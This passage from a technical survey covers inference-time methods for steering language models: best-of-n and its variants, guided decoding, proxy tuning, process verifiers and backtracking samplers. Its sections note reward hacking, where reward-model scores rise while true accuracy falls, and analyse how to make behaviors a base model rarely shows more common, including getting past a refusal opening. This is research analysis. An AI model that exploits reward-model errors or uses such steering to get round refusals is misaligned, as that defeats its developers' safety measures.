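Huang and colleagues then tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, generating about 20,000 responses per problem from each base model and scoring them with four reward models. With the smallest reward model, the 1.4-billion-parameter OASST, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the scores kept rising. At n = 8,192, all four base models in the table below were less accurate than with a single response. With the other three reward models, accuracy at n = 8,192 was higher than with a single response in every case. The table gives the relative change in accuracy with OASST and with ARMO-RM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and includes Huang and colleagues' own algorithm,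 InferenceTimePessimism.

| Base model | Best-of-8,192, OASST | InferenceTimePessimism, OASST | Best-of-8,192, ARMO-RM | InferenceTimePessimism, ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small (7B) | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Later tests suggest that such falls are uncommon at the values of n people normally use. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model with 32 responses per prompt, and the few failures were all in code generation. They also drew 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two math tests, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. Accuracy did not clearly fall with any reward model that was given both the question and the answer. When they withheld the question, accuracy on MATH-500 with one reward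 model peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256.

These results are consistent with those of Huang and colleagues, who used up to 8,192 drafts and saw the fall with their smallest reward model. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve, because an error confined to the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect until n approaches 1/δ. A reward model that works well at 256 drafts may fail at 100,000, and rare behaviors require far more drafts than that.

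### How InferenceTimePessimism avoids the fall

InferenceTimePessimism is the algorithm mentioned earlier whose weights rise linearly with the reward. The exact formula is:

weight = max(0, (score − λ)/β)

The developer sets β, which controls how cautious the algorithm is. The algorithm draws n responses and computes the λ that makes their average weight equal to 1. It then goes through a set of drafts, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one further draft.

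Suppose the three responses with base probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 have scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. With β = 0.1, InferenceTimePessimism sets λ to −0.045 and multiplies the base probabilities by weights of 0.45, 5.45 and 10.45, which gives final probabilities of about 41%, 49% and 10%. Using more drafts makes these figures more exact but doesn't move them further from the base distribution. If the top-scoring response is actually bad, best-of-1,000 returns it more than 99.99% of the time, compared with about 10% for InferenceTimePessimism.

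In best-of-n, the number of drafts determines both how much the program searches and how heavily it relies on the scores. InferenceTimePessimism separates the two. For a fixed β, its guarantee holds for every sufficiently large n. The table shows the benefit with a weak reward model, although Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each case. With a good reward model, relying less on the scores reduces the gain, and on Mistral-7B the algorithm gained about 10 points less than best-of-n.

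The same caution limits how far the algorithm can move the model from its base distribution. No weight can exceed roughly R/β, and the number of drafts required also grows in proportion to R/β. Raising a behavior's probability from one in a billion to one in two takes a weight of 500 million. With R = 1, that requires a β of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and hundreds of millions of drafts. At that setting, the error term in the algorithm's guarantee, ε²/β, is 500 million times ε², so most of the protection against a faulty reward model is lost.

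*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proposes a simpler remedy, which is to draw n responses and return a random one from the n/M highest-scoring, where the developer fixes M. With n = 10,000 and M = 100, the program picks at random from the top 100 responses. However large n gets, no response becomes more than about M times as likely as under the base model, and the guaranteed win rate no longer falls as n increases. The paper also proves that when the goal is win rate, ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee. It argues that win rate is a better goal than average reward when the reward model was trained on pairs of responses, and that Huang and colleagues' case against best-of-n may therefore be overstated.

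### Newer variants and rare behaviors

Many variants appeared in 2025 and 2026, but the limit of n × p still applies to those that only choose among the base model's drafts. If the number of drafts varies, n is the average. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N* proves that methods that only sample and score need about M drafts in the worst case to match a target distribution that makes responses up to M times as likely as the base model does, even with a perfect reward model.

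*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces picking the top-scoring draft with a random draw in which each draft's probability is proportional to exp(score/β). As n grows, the output distribution approaches the reward-tilted distribution, and for rewards between 0 and 1 the KL divergence between them is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. This guarantee is useful for mild steering, but raising a one-in-a-billion behavior to one in two takes a β of about 0.048, and the bound then falls to 1 nat only when n reaches 250 million.

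Khalaf and colleagues' variant, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of responses and returns the best. When scores are uniformly distributed, its divergence from the base model is within 0.007 nats of the tilt's at the same average reward. Their HedgeTune procedure uses examples with known true rewards to find where quality peaks. In one experiment, they drew 60,000 responses from Pythia 1.4B and made the reward model misleading for the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more responses to choose from, a well-tuned soft best-of-n had an average true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a smaller benefit from soft selection in robot control with 75 candidates per choice. No single setting was best for both safe task completion and avoiding violations under every type of error.

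Other variants use drafts more efficiently. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) decides after each draft whether another is worth generating, and reached the same reward as best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer generations. A 35% saving would still only cut 693 million drafts to about 450 million. *AdaBoN* (2025) divides a fixed total among prompts, giving more drafts to those with more to gain. Yano and colleagues stop early when the scores suggest that wrong answers are about to be selected over correct ones. Their method needs no reference answers, but it must infer two groups from the scores alone, which is hard when one group has a single member or none.

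Changing p means changing the distribution that the drafts come from. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) adjusts both the base model's temperature and the weight on the reward, and reports less reward hacking in math and in questions about images. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the model for the selection step that will follow, using a reward transformed to suit best-of-n. This improved win rates after selection by up to 3% to 8% over other fine-tuning methods. Selection then starts from the fine-tuned model, in which a given behavior may be more or less common than before.

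## Changing next-token probabilities during generation

Guided decoding uses a second signal, called the guide, to adjust the probabilities of possible next tokens as the model writes, whereas best-of-n sampling chooses among finished drafts. Small changes to each token's probability compound over a response. For example, multiplying the probability of each token in a 100-token response by 1.23 makes the response about a billion times as likely.

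### From whole responses to single tokens

The reward-tilted distribution assigns probabilities to complete responses, but a model has to choose each token before the response has a reward. The missing piece is a number for unfinished text. Let s stand for the prompt and the response so far. The soft value of s is

V(s) = β ln [ average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions of s ]

where r is the reward of the completed response. Once the response is finished there is nothing left to average, so V equals the reward. The probability of the next token v is then

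π_β(v | s) = π_ref(v | s) × exp(V(s, v)/β) / exp(V(s)/β)

where (s, v) is the text with v added. Multiplying these probabilities over a whole response makes each denominator cancel the numerator from the step before. All that remains is the base probability times exp(r/β), divided by the denominator of the first step, which is the constant Z from the tilt formula. The token rule therefore reproduces the tilt exactly. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Reasoner*, state the same rule in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, where the soft value after an action is a "soft Q-function".

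We can check this using a language with two tokens, A and B, and responses two tokens long. The base model starts with A 90% of the time. After A, it writes either token with equal probability, and after B, it writes A 80% of the time. With β at about 0.434, each point of reward multiplies a response's weight by 10.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × exp(r/β) | Tilted probability |
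|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 6.4% |
| AB | 0.45 | 1 | 4.5 | 64.0% |
| BA | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 1.1% |
| BB | 0.02 | 2 | 2.0 | 28.5% |

The token rule averages the weights over the base model's continuations. The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 after A and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 20.8 after B. Multiplying by the base probabilities of the first token gives 4.95 for A and 2.08 for B, so the steered model starts with B 29.6% of the time. It then writes a second B with probability 20/20.8, or 96.2%. The probability of writing B twice is therefore 28.5%, which matches the table, as do the probabilities of the other three responses.

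### Expected rewards and scores for unfinished text

Controlled Decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues, uses a rule of the same form with a different value. It multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV*), where λ replaces 1/β and V* is the average reward the base model would get if it finished the response unsteered. This rule exactly solves a different problem, which weighs each token's gain in expected reward against the KL divergence of that token alone. Mudgal and colleagues call their tokenwise formulation "more restrictive" than the usual one for whole responses.

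The two values differ because the soft value takes later steering into account, while Controlled Decoding uses the expected reward if the base model writes the rest. In the example, that reward is 0.5 after A but 0.4 after B, because the base model seldom follows B with another B. At the same strength, Controlled Decoding therefore lowers the probability of B as the first token from 10% to 8.1%, and BB ends up with a probability of 7.8%, compared with 28.5% under the soft value.

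This matters most for rare behaviors. Suppose a behavior occurs in one in a billion responses, and every response that shows it opens with a token whose probability is one in a thousand. After that token, the behavior's probability is only one in a million. With a yes-or-no reward and β at about 0.048, the exact rule raises the opening token's probability from 0.1% to 50%, while the expected-reward rule multiplies the token's weight by only about 1.00002. A developer could compensate by setting λ to about seven million, but then an error of 0.001 percentage points in the estimated chance of success would outweigh everything else.

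Mudgal and colleagues trained value functions for PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. Token-by-token guidance did little for helpfulness and harmlessness. They had more success with a variant that samples several short blocks of text, keeps the one with the highest estimated value and continues from there. When the goal was longer responses, choosing among 6 blocks at a time did about as well as best-of-50. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the variant improved a lot on the base model but fell short of best-of-n. Even for finished responses, the value functions matched human preferences on only 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model. However, a value function trained for PaLM 2-XXS could steer larger PaLM 2 models without retraining.

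Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, do without a value function. Their method takes the k most probable next tokens, attaches each one to the text so far, and scores the result with an ordinary reward model. The total for a token v is

score(v) = (base model's score for v) + w × r(s, v)

and the program either picks the token with the highest total or samples according to the totals. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with w = 1.5 and k = 10, ARGS raised the average reward by about 20% over greedy decoding. GPT-4 rated its responses at least as good in 64% of comparisons.

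The weakness is that an ordinary reward model is trained to compare finished responses, so its score for half a sentence may mean very little. Khanov and colleagues saw signs of this. As they increased w, giving more weight to each token's immediate score, the average reward of the finished responses rose and then fell, even though they measured it with the same reward model they used for steering.

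The original ARGS experiments limited responses to 128 tokens. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, tried ARGS on a test that calls for longer answers and got gibberish with a reward weight of w = 1.5, so they lowered w to 0.4. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, found that ARGS made Qwen3-1.7B somewhat safer on harmful requests but much worse at general instructions, where its average score from a separate reward model fell from 1.8 to −9.6. When they steered the same model with a value function trained to score partial responses, the score rose to 5.5.

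### A reward model that scores tokens

Xu and colleagues built a reward model that scores each token directly. Their guide is itself a language model, π_r, and the reward it assigns to a response is the logarithm of the response's probability under π_r. Because that logarithm is a sum over tokens, every token has its own score. The guide learns from the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses as an ordinary reward model. During generation, the program samples the next token from

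π(v | s) = π_ref(v | s) × π_r(v | s)^(1/β), rescaled to add up to 1

This method takes one pass through each model per token. With a 7B base model and a 7B guide, it generated 128 tokens in 7.3 seconds, compared with 131 seconds for a method that generates a short continuation for every candidate token before scoring it.

Requiring rewards to be log-probabilities looks like a serious restriction, since log-probabilities are never positive and the probabilities behind them have to add up to 1. Xu and colleagues prove that nothing is lost. For any reward r, define

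π_r(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / (sum of exp(r(x, z)) over all responses z)

The logarithm of π_r differs from r only by the logarithm of the sum, which is the same for every response to the prompt. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the preference between two responses, and it doesn't change the tilted distribution because Z cancels it. So for every ordinary reward model, there is a π_r whose logarithm gives the same tilt when used as the reward.

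The theorem shows that this kind of guide can match KL-regularized training, but not that it can produce any behavior. If the reward is bounded and β is fixed, the ceiling of exp(R/β) applies to both methods, and a behavior that the reward doesn't favor won't become common under either. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a network of practical size can represent the required π_r, or that the preference data contain enough information to learn it.

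The sampler can also depart from the theorem, because the theorem concerns whole responses and the sampler rescales the probabilities at every token. In the two-token example, if the guide π_r is proportional to exp(r/β) over the four responses and is used with an exponent of 1, the sampler writes BB 48.6% of the time, whereas the tilted distribution gives it 28.5%. The guide puts too much probability on B as the first token because it doesn't account for how rarely the base model writes B twice. A guide with first-token probabilities of 20.9% for A and 79.1% for B would make the sampler exact, but fitting rewards to complete responses may not find it.

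Kim and colleagues instead have the base model and the guide generate responses together during training, and use reinforcement learning to update only the guide. They prove that if the combined model reaches the optimum, the guide's log-probabilities match the soft values divided by β. In their experiments on math and translation, training a guide built on Qwen2.5-1.5B alongside a frozen 3B model worked better than fine-tuning the 3B model itself. The same guide also improved a 14B model.

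GenARM performed well despite the gap. GPT-4 preferred its responses in 65% of comparisons with ARGS and preferred those of ARGS in 26%. Against direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes the base model on preference pairs, GenARM won 48% of comparisons and lost 45%. Steering Tulu 2 70B with a 7B guide closed more than 70% of the difference in win rate between that model and its DPO version. GenARM also beat best-of-16, which generates 16 responses and returns one, in direct comparisons. However, best-of-16 scored higher when both methods were compared with GPT-4's answers on a length-adjusted metric.

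### Proxy tuning

Proxy tuning gets its guide from two existing models, a small model before and after fine-tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, compute the next-token logits of both, subtract one set from the other, and add the difference to the logits of a larger model:

steered logits = large model + (small tuned model − small untuned model)

Subtracting logits amounts to dividing probabilities. Suppose fine-tuning raised a token's probability in the small model from 0.1% to 50%. If the large model also starts at 0.1%, it ends at 50% too. If it starts at 0.001%, it reaches only about 1%, because the method transfers the relative change and not the final probability.

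Liu and colleagues steered Llama 2 70B with pairs of 7B models. In the first four rows of the table, the tuned model in the pair was Llama 2 7B Chat. In the other rows, it was a 7B model trained on math problems or on Python code.

| Test | 70B base | 7B tuned model alone | 70B steered | 70B fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Toxic responses (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
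| Answers both true and informative | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| GSM8K math, chat guide | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| GSM8K math, math guide | 9.6% | 40.6% | 53.9% | 67.9% |
| Writing Python functions, pass@10 | 62.0% | 68.9% | 70.7% | 89.2% |
| Data science code, pass@10 | 43.9% | 53.6% | 50.6% | 67.6% |

(Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of 10 sampled solutions is correct.)

Averaged over five measures of general chat ability, proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the 70B base model and its chat version, and 91% for the 13B model. The steered model nearly matched the fine-tuned one on tasks where fine-tuning mostly changes how the model responds, such as following instructions or declining to continue hateful text. It closed only about half the gap on math with the chat guide, and about a third on writing Python functions. On data science code, the steered 70B model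 did worse than the 7B guide alone.

The math guide also changed how the models formatted their answers. Its training solutions end with four hash signs followed by the answer, a format that Liu and colleagues describe as extremely unlikely for the base model. At least 99.7% of the steered models' solutions used it. Selection could have produced the format only if the base model happened to write it, whereas proxy tuning made its tokens the most likely ones at the point where they were needed.

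The method needs the large model's logits, which companies often withhold. When Liu and colleagues tried it on GPT-3.5, the interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so they could test it only on multiple-choice questions about recent news. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

The original version also requires all three models to share a vocabulary. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, remove this requirement by converting each model's predictions from tokens to single bytes. They steered Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of 1B OLMo 2 models. On GSM8K, the base Llama model scored 55.3% and the tuned 1B model 51.9%, but the combination scored 76.6% because it had the larger model's ability and the smaller one's training in working step by step. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests instruction following, steering raised the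 base Llama model's win rate from 0.9% to 33.5%, the same as the tuned 1B model's.

### What an unrestricted guide could do

Proxy tuning approximates an identity that Hayase and colleagues write out: the logits of a fine-tuned model equal those of its base plus the difference between the two. The identity doesn't depend on where the second model came from. Let q be any distribution over responses that gives every permitted token a positive probability, and let the guide add

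ln q(v | s) − ln π_ref(v | s)

to the base model's log-probability for each token v. The base terms cancel, which leaves ln q(v | s). The steered model then has q's next-token probabilities at every step, so it gives every complete response the same probability as q does.

If the base model were GPT-2 and the target distribution q were that of a system that proves hard theorems, the steered GPT-2 would write correct proofs, but the guide would have to supply all the mathematics. Reweighting token by token is therefore no more restrictive than reweighting whole responses. For a behavior that the base model shows once in a billion responses, a perfect guide would need one generation, while best-of-n would need hundreds of millions. Guided decoding is limited by how much the guide has learned about which tokens lead to the behavior.

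The guide's training data therefore matters. In one of Mudgal and colleagues' training methods, the base model writes responses and the value function learns to predict their rewards. A one-in-a-billion behavior will almost never appear in those responses, and without an example the value function can't learn which openings lead to it. The math guide in the proxy-tuning experiment was trained on 7,500 worked solutions in the required format, so it could learn that format even though the base model rarely produced it.

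A guide with outside information usually comes from fine-tuning a model, though that model can be much smaller than the one being steered. This avoids training the large model, but every token generated with the guide takes extra computation. Stronger steering also doesn't make up for missing information. Liu and colleagues multiplied the logit difference by a factor between 0.2 and 2. Larger factors made answers to misleading questions more truthful, but the answers were most informative at 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering made the model decline to answer more often.

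### Keeping to the base model's top tokens

Many methods don't let the guide consider the whole vocabulary. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, steer models to obey a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. At each step they take the base model's 10 most probable tokens and choose the one with the highest value of

base logit + 0.05 × learned reward + 2 × (base logit − logit under a neutral system prompt)

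The term in parentheses is large for tokens that the system prompt made more likely. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, SyRuP raised an AI judge's average rating from 3.25 to 3.95 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for GenARM, 3.60 for best-of-n and 3.19 for ARGS. SyRuP took 2.2 times as long per token as ordinary decoding, GenARM 2.8 times and ARGS 5.1 times.

Kim and colleagues limit the choice to the 10 highest-ranked tokens to keep the text fluent and avoid scoring the whole vocabulary. This removes the freedom that the identity depends on, because tokens ranked below 10th are discarded before steering and no guide can restore them. Ten choices at each of 100 steps still allow 10¹⁰⁰ responses, including many that are polite or follow a format the model already uses. But if the hash signs in the math experiment had ranked below 10th, the limit would have made that format impossible.

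Khanov and colleagues found little difference between k = 10 and k = 40 in ARGS, but their goal was helpful and harmless replies, which a chat model can easily produce from its most probable tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence about rare targets. Keeping k small also saves compute in ARGS, which runs the reward model on every candidate. Proxy tuning and GenARM have less need to limit the candidates because their guides are language models that score the entire vocabulary in a single pass.

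A guide's estimates can also determine which tokens to remove. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that the base model will finish a response safely after each possible next token. They remove every token whose chance is below a threshold c and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. They argue that exponential weighting amplifies small errors in the estimates, while a filter is affected only when an error moves a token across the threshold. With exact estimates, there is also a guaranteed limit on how often the filter interferes with responses that would have been safe anyway. For example, if the base model is safe 95% of the time on every prompt and c is 0.5, the filter affects at most 5.3% of those responses.

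Such a filter suits a behavior that is already common. If the behavior starts with a probability of one in a billion, a threshold of 0.5 would usually remove every possible first token, and a threshold low enough to keep some would hardly favor the behavior.

### Steering only some of the tokens

Hu and colleagues apply a guide only at steps where the base model is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution and apply the guide when the entropy exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was usually around 1 nat, about the uncertainty of an even choice among 2.7 tokens. The guide is a value function that scores only the base model's top tokens. In most experiments, it was the same size as the base model.

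The experiments covered Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion, tested on harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. In nearly every case, the score peaked when the guide steered between 20% and 80% of tokens, and steering the rest brought no further gain or made the output worse. Steering about 20% of tokens usually matched best-of-8 sampling with roughly a quarter of the computation. Steering the same share of tokens chosen at random worked less well. Steering only the first part of the response was competitive for safety but not for helpfulness.

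One likely reason is that the value function's estimates are noisy. When the base model is nearly certain of the next token, it is usually right, so steering with noisy estimates can make the output worse. When the value function steered every token, increasing its weight made Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B considerably worse at following general instructions. When it steered fewer tokens, the higher weight gave better results.

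With 20% to 40% of tokens steered, Qwen3 base models matched or beat their instruct versions on most tests. Llama 3 base models caught up with theirs on safety but still lagged on helpfulness and honesty, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the base models' lack of fluency. The main scores may overstate the method's performance because they come from a reward model in the same Skywork series as the one used to train the value functions. However, a smaller check using GPT-4o gave similar relative results.

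A capable base model shows all of these target behaviors fairly often. For rare behaviors, the entropy test may skip the steps that matter most. Suppose a model opens its reply to some request with a refusal 99.9% of the time. The entropy at that first token is at most about 0.02 nats, far below the threshold, so the guide never acts there. Any behavior that requires a different opening then stays at or below 0.1%, however good the guide is at later steps. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens can strongly affect what follows.

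## Checking partial responses to reach rare ones

Besides adjusting the next token's probabilities, a program that can score unfinished text can reject a bad step, sample a replacement, and continue only from steps that pass. To do this, it needs a process verifier, which checks whether a partial response can still lead to an acceptable one.

### Retrying one step at a time

Suppose an acceptable response needs 20 correct steps, where a step might be a token, a line of code or a stage in a proof. The base model gets each step right with probability 0.1, provided the earlier ones are right. A whole draft is then acceptable with probability 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so sampling whole drafts takes about 10²⁰ attempts. With a perfect process verifier, the program samples the first step until the verifier accepts one, which takes 10 tries on average, then does the same for each later step, finishing after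 about 200 tries.

The difference is that retrying preserves earlier successes. If the steps have probabilities p₁ to p_D, the average costs are

whole drafts: 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_D)

single steps: 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_D

The output moves just as far from the base distribution either way. Making this response certain requires a KL divergence of at least ln(10²⁰), or 46 nats, but the program can now produce the response in 200 short tries.

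*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind, counting each token the model generates as one query. In its example, the model writes D binary digits at random, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Sampling whole strings until one is acceptable takes 2ᴰ × D queries on average, while retrying each digit with a perfect process verifier takes 2D. For 30 digits, the first method takes 32 billion queries and the second takes 60.

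However, a perfect process verifier may be very hard to build. Botta and colleagues also describe a task based on the knapsack problem, in which the program must choose numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Checking a finished answer is easy, but finding one is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. A perfect process verifier would make finding an answer easy, so the verifier must be hard to compute.

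### Valid responses in the wrong proportions

Retrying each step finds an acceptable response, but it doesn't sample acceptable responses in the proportions the base model would. A yes-or-no verifier accepts every prefix that could still succeed, however unlikely success is. Suppose a model starts half its responses one way and half another, and 99% of the first kind are acceptable but only 1% of the second. Then 99% of the model's acceptable responses start the first way. The stepwise procedure accepts both openings and retries later steps until it succeeds, so it produces equal numbers of each.

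The proportions hardly matter for a proof or a piece of code, where one valid answer is enough. When they matter, the decoding program can accept each step with probability proportional to the chance that the base model will then finish acceptably. If those chances are known, this reproduces guided decoding's exact token rule.

### How small errors add up

In the 20-step example, suppose the verifier accepts every correct step but also 1% of wrong ones. About 92% of accepted steps are then correct, and the chance that all 20 are correct is 18%. If the verifier accepts 0.1% of wrong steps, the chance is 84%. If it accepts 10%, the chance is about three in a million, which is still far higher than 10⁻²⁰. At that last rate, a program that could reliably check finished answers would need about 380,000 runs to get a correct one.

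Errors in estimated probabilities add up too. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random and the target is text without any *c*. The verifier is correct except that it slightly overrates every prefix ending in *a*. If it overrates them by 10%, stepwise sampling picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The average number of *a*'s is then 1.5 standard deviations too high in a text of 1,000 letters, and nearly five in a text of 10,000. At that length the output distribution barely overlaps with the target, although no single estimate was off by more than 10%.

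In the second example, the verifier's score is always one step late, so it reflects every token except the newest. All the candidates for the next token get the same score, and stepwise sampling reproduces the base model. But the score reflects the chosen token one step later, when a program that could delete text could still use that information.

### Going back further than one step

Botta and colleagues tested deletion on a small model they had trained to write balanced brackets. They collected unusual prompts at which the model was about to make a mistake. When the model continued from these prompts, only 33% of the strings were valid. Deleting one token before continuing raised this to 37%, and deleting eight raised it to 79%. The errors often came from the preceding text, which was unlike the model's training data. With a trained verifier deciding when to delete, up to four times and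 six tokens each time, 92% of the strings were valid.

They then had CodeLlama 7B write test cases for a simple Python function. Deletion raised the share of distinct, correct test cases from 66.0%, under the best ordinary sampling settings, to 71.4%. A perfect verifier would have raised it only to 71.9%, so the remaining failures came mostly from the model.

Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) prove in *Caterpillar of Thoughts* that a program that knows the expected number of tries remaining from every partial response never needs to undo more than its latest step. Real estimates are less reliable, so their practical version can return to any earlier point. They tested it with GPT-4 on 100 hard puzzles where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to 24. It solved 81%, counting the better of two runs. Tree of Thoughts, an older method that explores many branches level by level,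 solved 74% and used about a quarter more tokens.

### VGB, a random walk that backtracks

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, decides at random when to delete. It treats partial responses as a tree with the empty response at the root. Each prefix branches into its possible extensions, and complete responses are the leaves. The program holds one prefix s at a time and gives each possible move a weight:

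add step v: π_ref(v | s) × V̂(s, v)

delete the last step: V̂(s)

Here V̂ is the verifier's estimate of the chance of success. The program stays where it is half the time, which ensures that the walk settles into a stable distribution. Otherwise it chooses a move with probability proportional to the move's weight.

If the estimates are exact, the weights for adding a step sum to V̂(s), because a prefix's chance of success is the average of its extensions' chances. The program then deletes as often as it adds. If the verifier overrated a prefix, the lower scores of its extensions make the program delete more often than it adds. For example, if a prefix scored 0.8 but its extensions average 0.2, 80% of the program's moves from there are deletions.

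VGB's most useful property is that wrong scores for partial responses do not distort the final proportions. If each move's weight is multiplied by the base probability of the prefix it starts from, adding v to s and deleting it again both have the value π_ref(s, v) × V̂(s, v). A walk with this symmetry spends time at each point in proportion to the sum of the values on its connections. A complete response y has only one connection, with value π_ref(y) × V̂(y). If the program uses the true reward weight for complete responses, this value is exactly proportional to the response's probability in the reward-tilted distribution. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) proves a similar result for models that generate continuous data.

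Bad estimates can still make the walk slow. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth and final rewards are exact, the walk needs about H² × (1 + ε)⁴ moves for a response of H steps. It then has at least a 1/(8(1 + ε)H) chance of being at a complete response, so the program may have to run it several times. The number of operations per move can be as high as the action-level coverage coefficient, which is the largest factor by which the target makes any single step more likely than the base model does. In the 20-step example, that coefficient is 10, while the same ratio for whole responses is 10²⁰. If estimates are off by at most a factor of two, the total is around 2.6 million operations, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is far more than 200 but far less than 10²⁰.

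The accuracy condition is demanding for rare behaviors. The value function must give a prefix with a one-in-a-billion chance of success a score between 0.5 and 2 in a billion, and it must give a prefix with no chance exactly zero. Developers usually train value functions to minimize the average squared error, which barely changes if the function gives both prefixes zero. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that limiting the errors' absolute size isn't enough for any efficient algorithm. They relax the condition so that estimates need only be accurate on average over the target's responses, but the number of moves then grows as H⁵ and the guarantee is weaker. With 20 steps and ε = 1, the weaker guarantee ensures that responses making up 90% of the target each appear with at least 1/38,400 of their target probability. A developer could then use best-of-n to select among VGB's outputs.

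Azarmehr and colleagues' theory seems to give a more pessimistic answer, but it allows errors larger than VGB's guarantee covers. They construct a case in which every estimate of the remaining tries is within a small percentage of the truth, yet any algorithm needs exponentially many steps. A small percentage error in the remaining tries can be a huge error in the chance of success. With 200 steps left at probability 0.1 each, a 10% error amounts to 20 steps, which changes that chance by a factor of 10²⁰.

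VGB's measured gains are modest. On the bracket task, it combined accuracy and variety better than methods that sample and select short blocks, using a similar number of model queries. With VGB, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote Python test cases whose lengths matched the target distribution more closely than with stepwise sampling, but the types and the number of distinct cases hardly changed. When the same model wrote sentences without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's output more coherent. These experiments mostly measured how well short outputs matched a target distribution, and Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements usually require extra computation.

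To correct an early mistake, VGB must delete everything written after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts the algorithm to models that fill in blanks in any order. These models can erase a token anywhere in the text and keep the rest.

### Following several partial responses at once

VGB makes its moves one after another, which is slow. Particle filtering extends many partial responses in parallel, then copies the ones with high scores and drops those with low scores. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that its sampling error is at most

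√(H² × C_act × (1 + E) / N)

where N is the number of partial responses, C_act is the action-level coverage coefficient and E measures the verifier's error. With a perfect verifier, the 20-step example needs at most 400,000 partial responses for an error of 0.1. The time on parallel hardware grows only in proportion to H, compared with at least H² for VGB.

Golowich and colleagues compared particle filtering with best-of-32 on MATH-500, using Qwen2.5-1B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter process verifier. Particle filtering with 32 partial responses was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems. Surprisingly, making the verifier's scores worse estimates of probability often raised accuracy. Golowich and colleagues suspect that more extreme scores are better at eliminating wrong partial solutions, even if they distort the distribution.

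Beam search also keeps several partial responses, but in its common form it ranks them by the base model's own probabilities and uses a reward model only at the end. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, analyze this form for a single correct response. They define the token-level coverage coefficient at position t as

C_t = 1 / π_ref(correct token | correct prefix)

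The compute needed for the search depends mainly on the largest of these coefficients, C_max, whereas the compute needed to sample whole responses depends on their product.

Their analysis assumes that the program has access to samples but not exact probabilities, so ordinary beam search can overestimate rare tokens. If a one-in-a-million token appears once in 200 samples, its estimated probability is 0.5%. Enough of these overestimates can push the correct prefix out of the beam. He and colleagues construct a case in which ordinary beam search loses the correct answer at least half the time unless it draws more than C_max²/16 samples per prefix, or 625 when C_max is 100. Discarding tokens that appear too rarely makes the required number of samples roughly proportional to C_max, for a fixed length and accuracy.

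The improved version requires the correct prefix to be more probable than every other prefix of the same length, at every position. A long response can meet this condition and still be extremely rare, because even a model's most probable string may have a tiny probability. But a behavior that the model disfavors usually fails the condition. For example, if a model nearly always opens with a refusal, beam search will tend to keep the refusals. He and colleagues show that without the condition, a beam of width one can lose the correct answer at least 75% of the time, however many samples it draws.

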